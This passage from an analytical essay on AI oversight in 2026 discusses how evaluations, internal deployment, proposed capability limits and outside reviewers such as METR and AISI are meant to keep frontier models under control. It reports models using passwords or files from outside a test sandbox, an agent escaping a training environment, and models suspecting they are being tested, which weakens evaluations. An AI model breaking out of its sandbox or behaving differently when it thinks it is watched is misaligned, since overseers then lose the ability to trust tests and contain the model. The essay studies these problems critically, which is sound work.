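The question became more pressing when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used passwords or files from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. It also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)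 that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of the model had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose such a model completes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If we count all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its rate of misbehaviour. If we count only the 40 in which it did not write that it suspected a test, the bound is 7.5 per cent, 25 times as high. Even some of those 40 may not belong in the count, since a model can suspect a test without writing so.

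Discarding the other 960 tests may be too strict. A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently as a result, and one that always suspects a test might always behave well. However, AISI's figure comes from tests, so it does not show how often the model suspects a test in deployment. Researchers could check whether suspicion matters by comparing the model's behaviour with and without it, but with suspicion present in 96 per cent of tests, they have very few cases without it to compare.

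Tests are only one way to oversee a model. *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts, also considers monitoring models in use and investigating incidents afterwards. These methods matter more as tests become less informative, which makes METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring more serious.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company's staff may use a new model for months before customers see it, so checks at release come too late for some dangers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of a way to assess one such danger, that AI agents inside a company might start operating without its permission. METR ran the trial in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

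Safeguards can also be weaker on models used inside a company than on those offered to the public. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A company may accept weaker safeguards internally because its researchers need to study what a model does without restrictions, and because they are less likely than strangers to want help with a weapon. Neither reason applies when the danger comes from the model's own behavior rather than from its users.

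On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found the internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

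These employees have the best access to the evidence, and their doubts go against their financial interest. But readers cannot check how many of them have these doubts or what they saw. The doubts are also compatible with METR's agreement in October, which concerned the models of mid-July and depended on those models' limited capabilities.

### Proposals for limits before each step

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a stronger burden of proof six days after the Axios report. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future.

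Altman and Brockman's proposal gives the developer the burden of persuasion and makes inaction the default, but it leaves out most of what would make that burden binding. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman did write that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

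OpenAI says it stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. It cites this pause to argue for shared rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

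(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a language model gave the three words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product would be 1/64 and the perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Better predictors have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number, any company can calculate it, and it stays informative for longer than an exam on which models soon get full marks.

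Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

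Kaplan objects to the measure of capability, and Altman and Brockman could keep their rule with a different measure. But the choice of measure determines when a company has to show that its model is safe. If a dangerous model never reaches the limit, its developer never has to prove its safety.

Amodei had made his own proposal in September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He also wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the company's training process as well as its finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea.

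### Who reviews, and on what terms

Anthropic began to carry out this commitment in October. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. It kept no right to veto their publication of a risk analysis.

METR did its October 20 review under older and worse terms. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have stopped publication or removed any passage. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. A company with this veto can allow mild criticism and block the most severe, which normally makes a favourable review less convincing. But the criticism published here was severe enough that the veto seems to have mattered little.

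METR had extensive private data for the November review of automated research. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information.

METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This puts it in a stronger position than the auditors that companies are to hire under the federal accord, since a company can replace an auditor it finds too strict. But companies can influence an evaluator without paying it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable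 ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

The last objection is the most serious. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to change. Six visiting reviewers have no such power over an AI company, which can also send them away. They can publish, however, and METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate, which is some reason to think that social ties have not silenced METR.

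AISI is independent of the companies in a way METR is not, because taxpayers fund it. The UK government says AISI tests leading models before and after deployment and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. But AISI has no power to block a release, and developers decide how much access to give it beforehand. Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude. A model can find gaps in an argument, but its review is poor evidence of whether models like it are trustworthy.

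Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers cannot yet verify much. She considers companies' claims about the loss of human control too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in developing AI faster could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly.

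Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. A full description of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, and training details are valuable to competitors. Cotra accepts that redactions are unavoidable. But Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict on the speed of Anthropic's research without the evidence behind it, and so had to trust the reviewer much as it had trusted the company.
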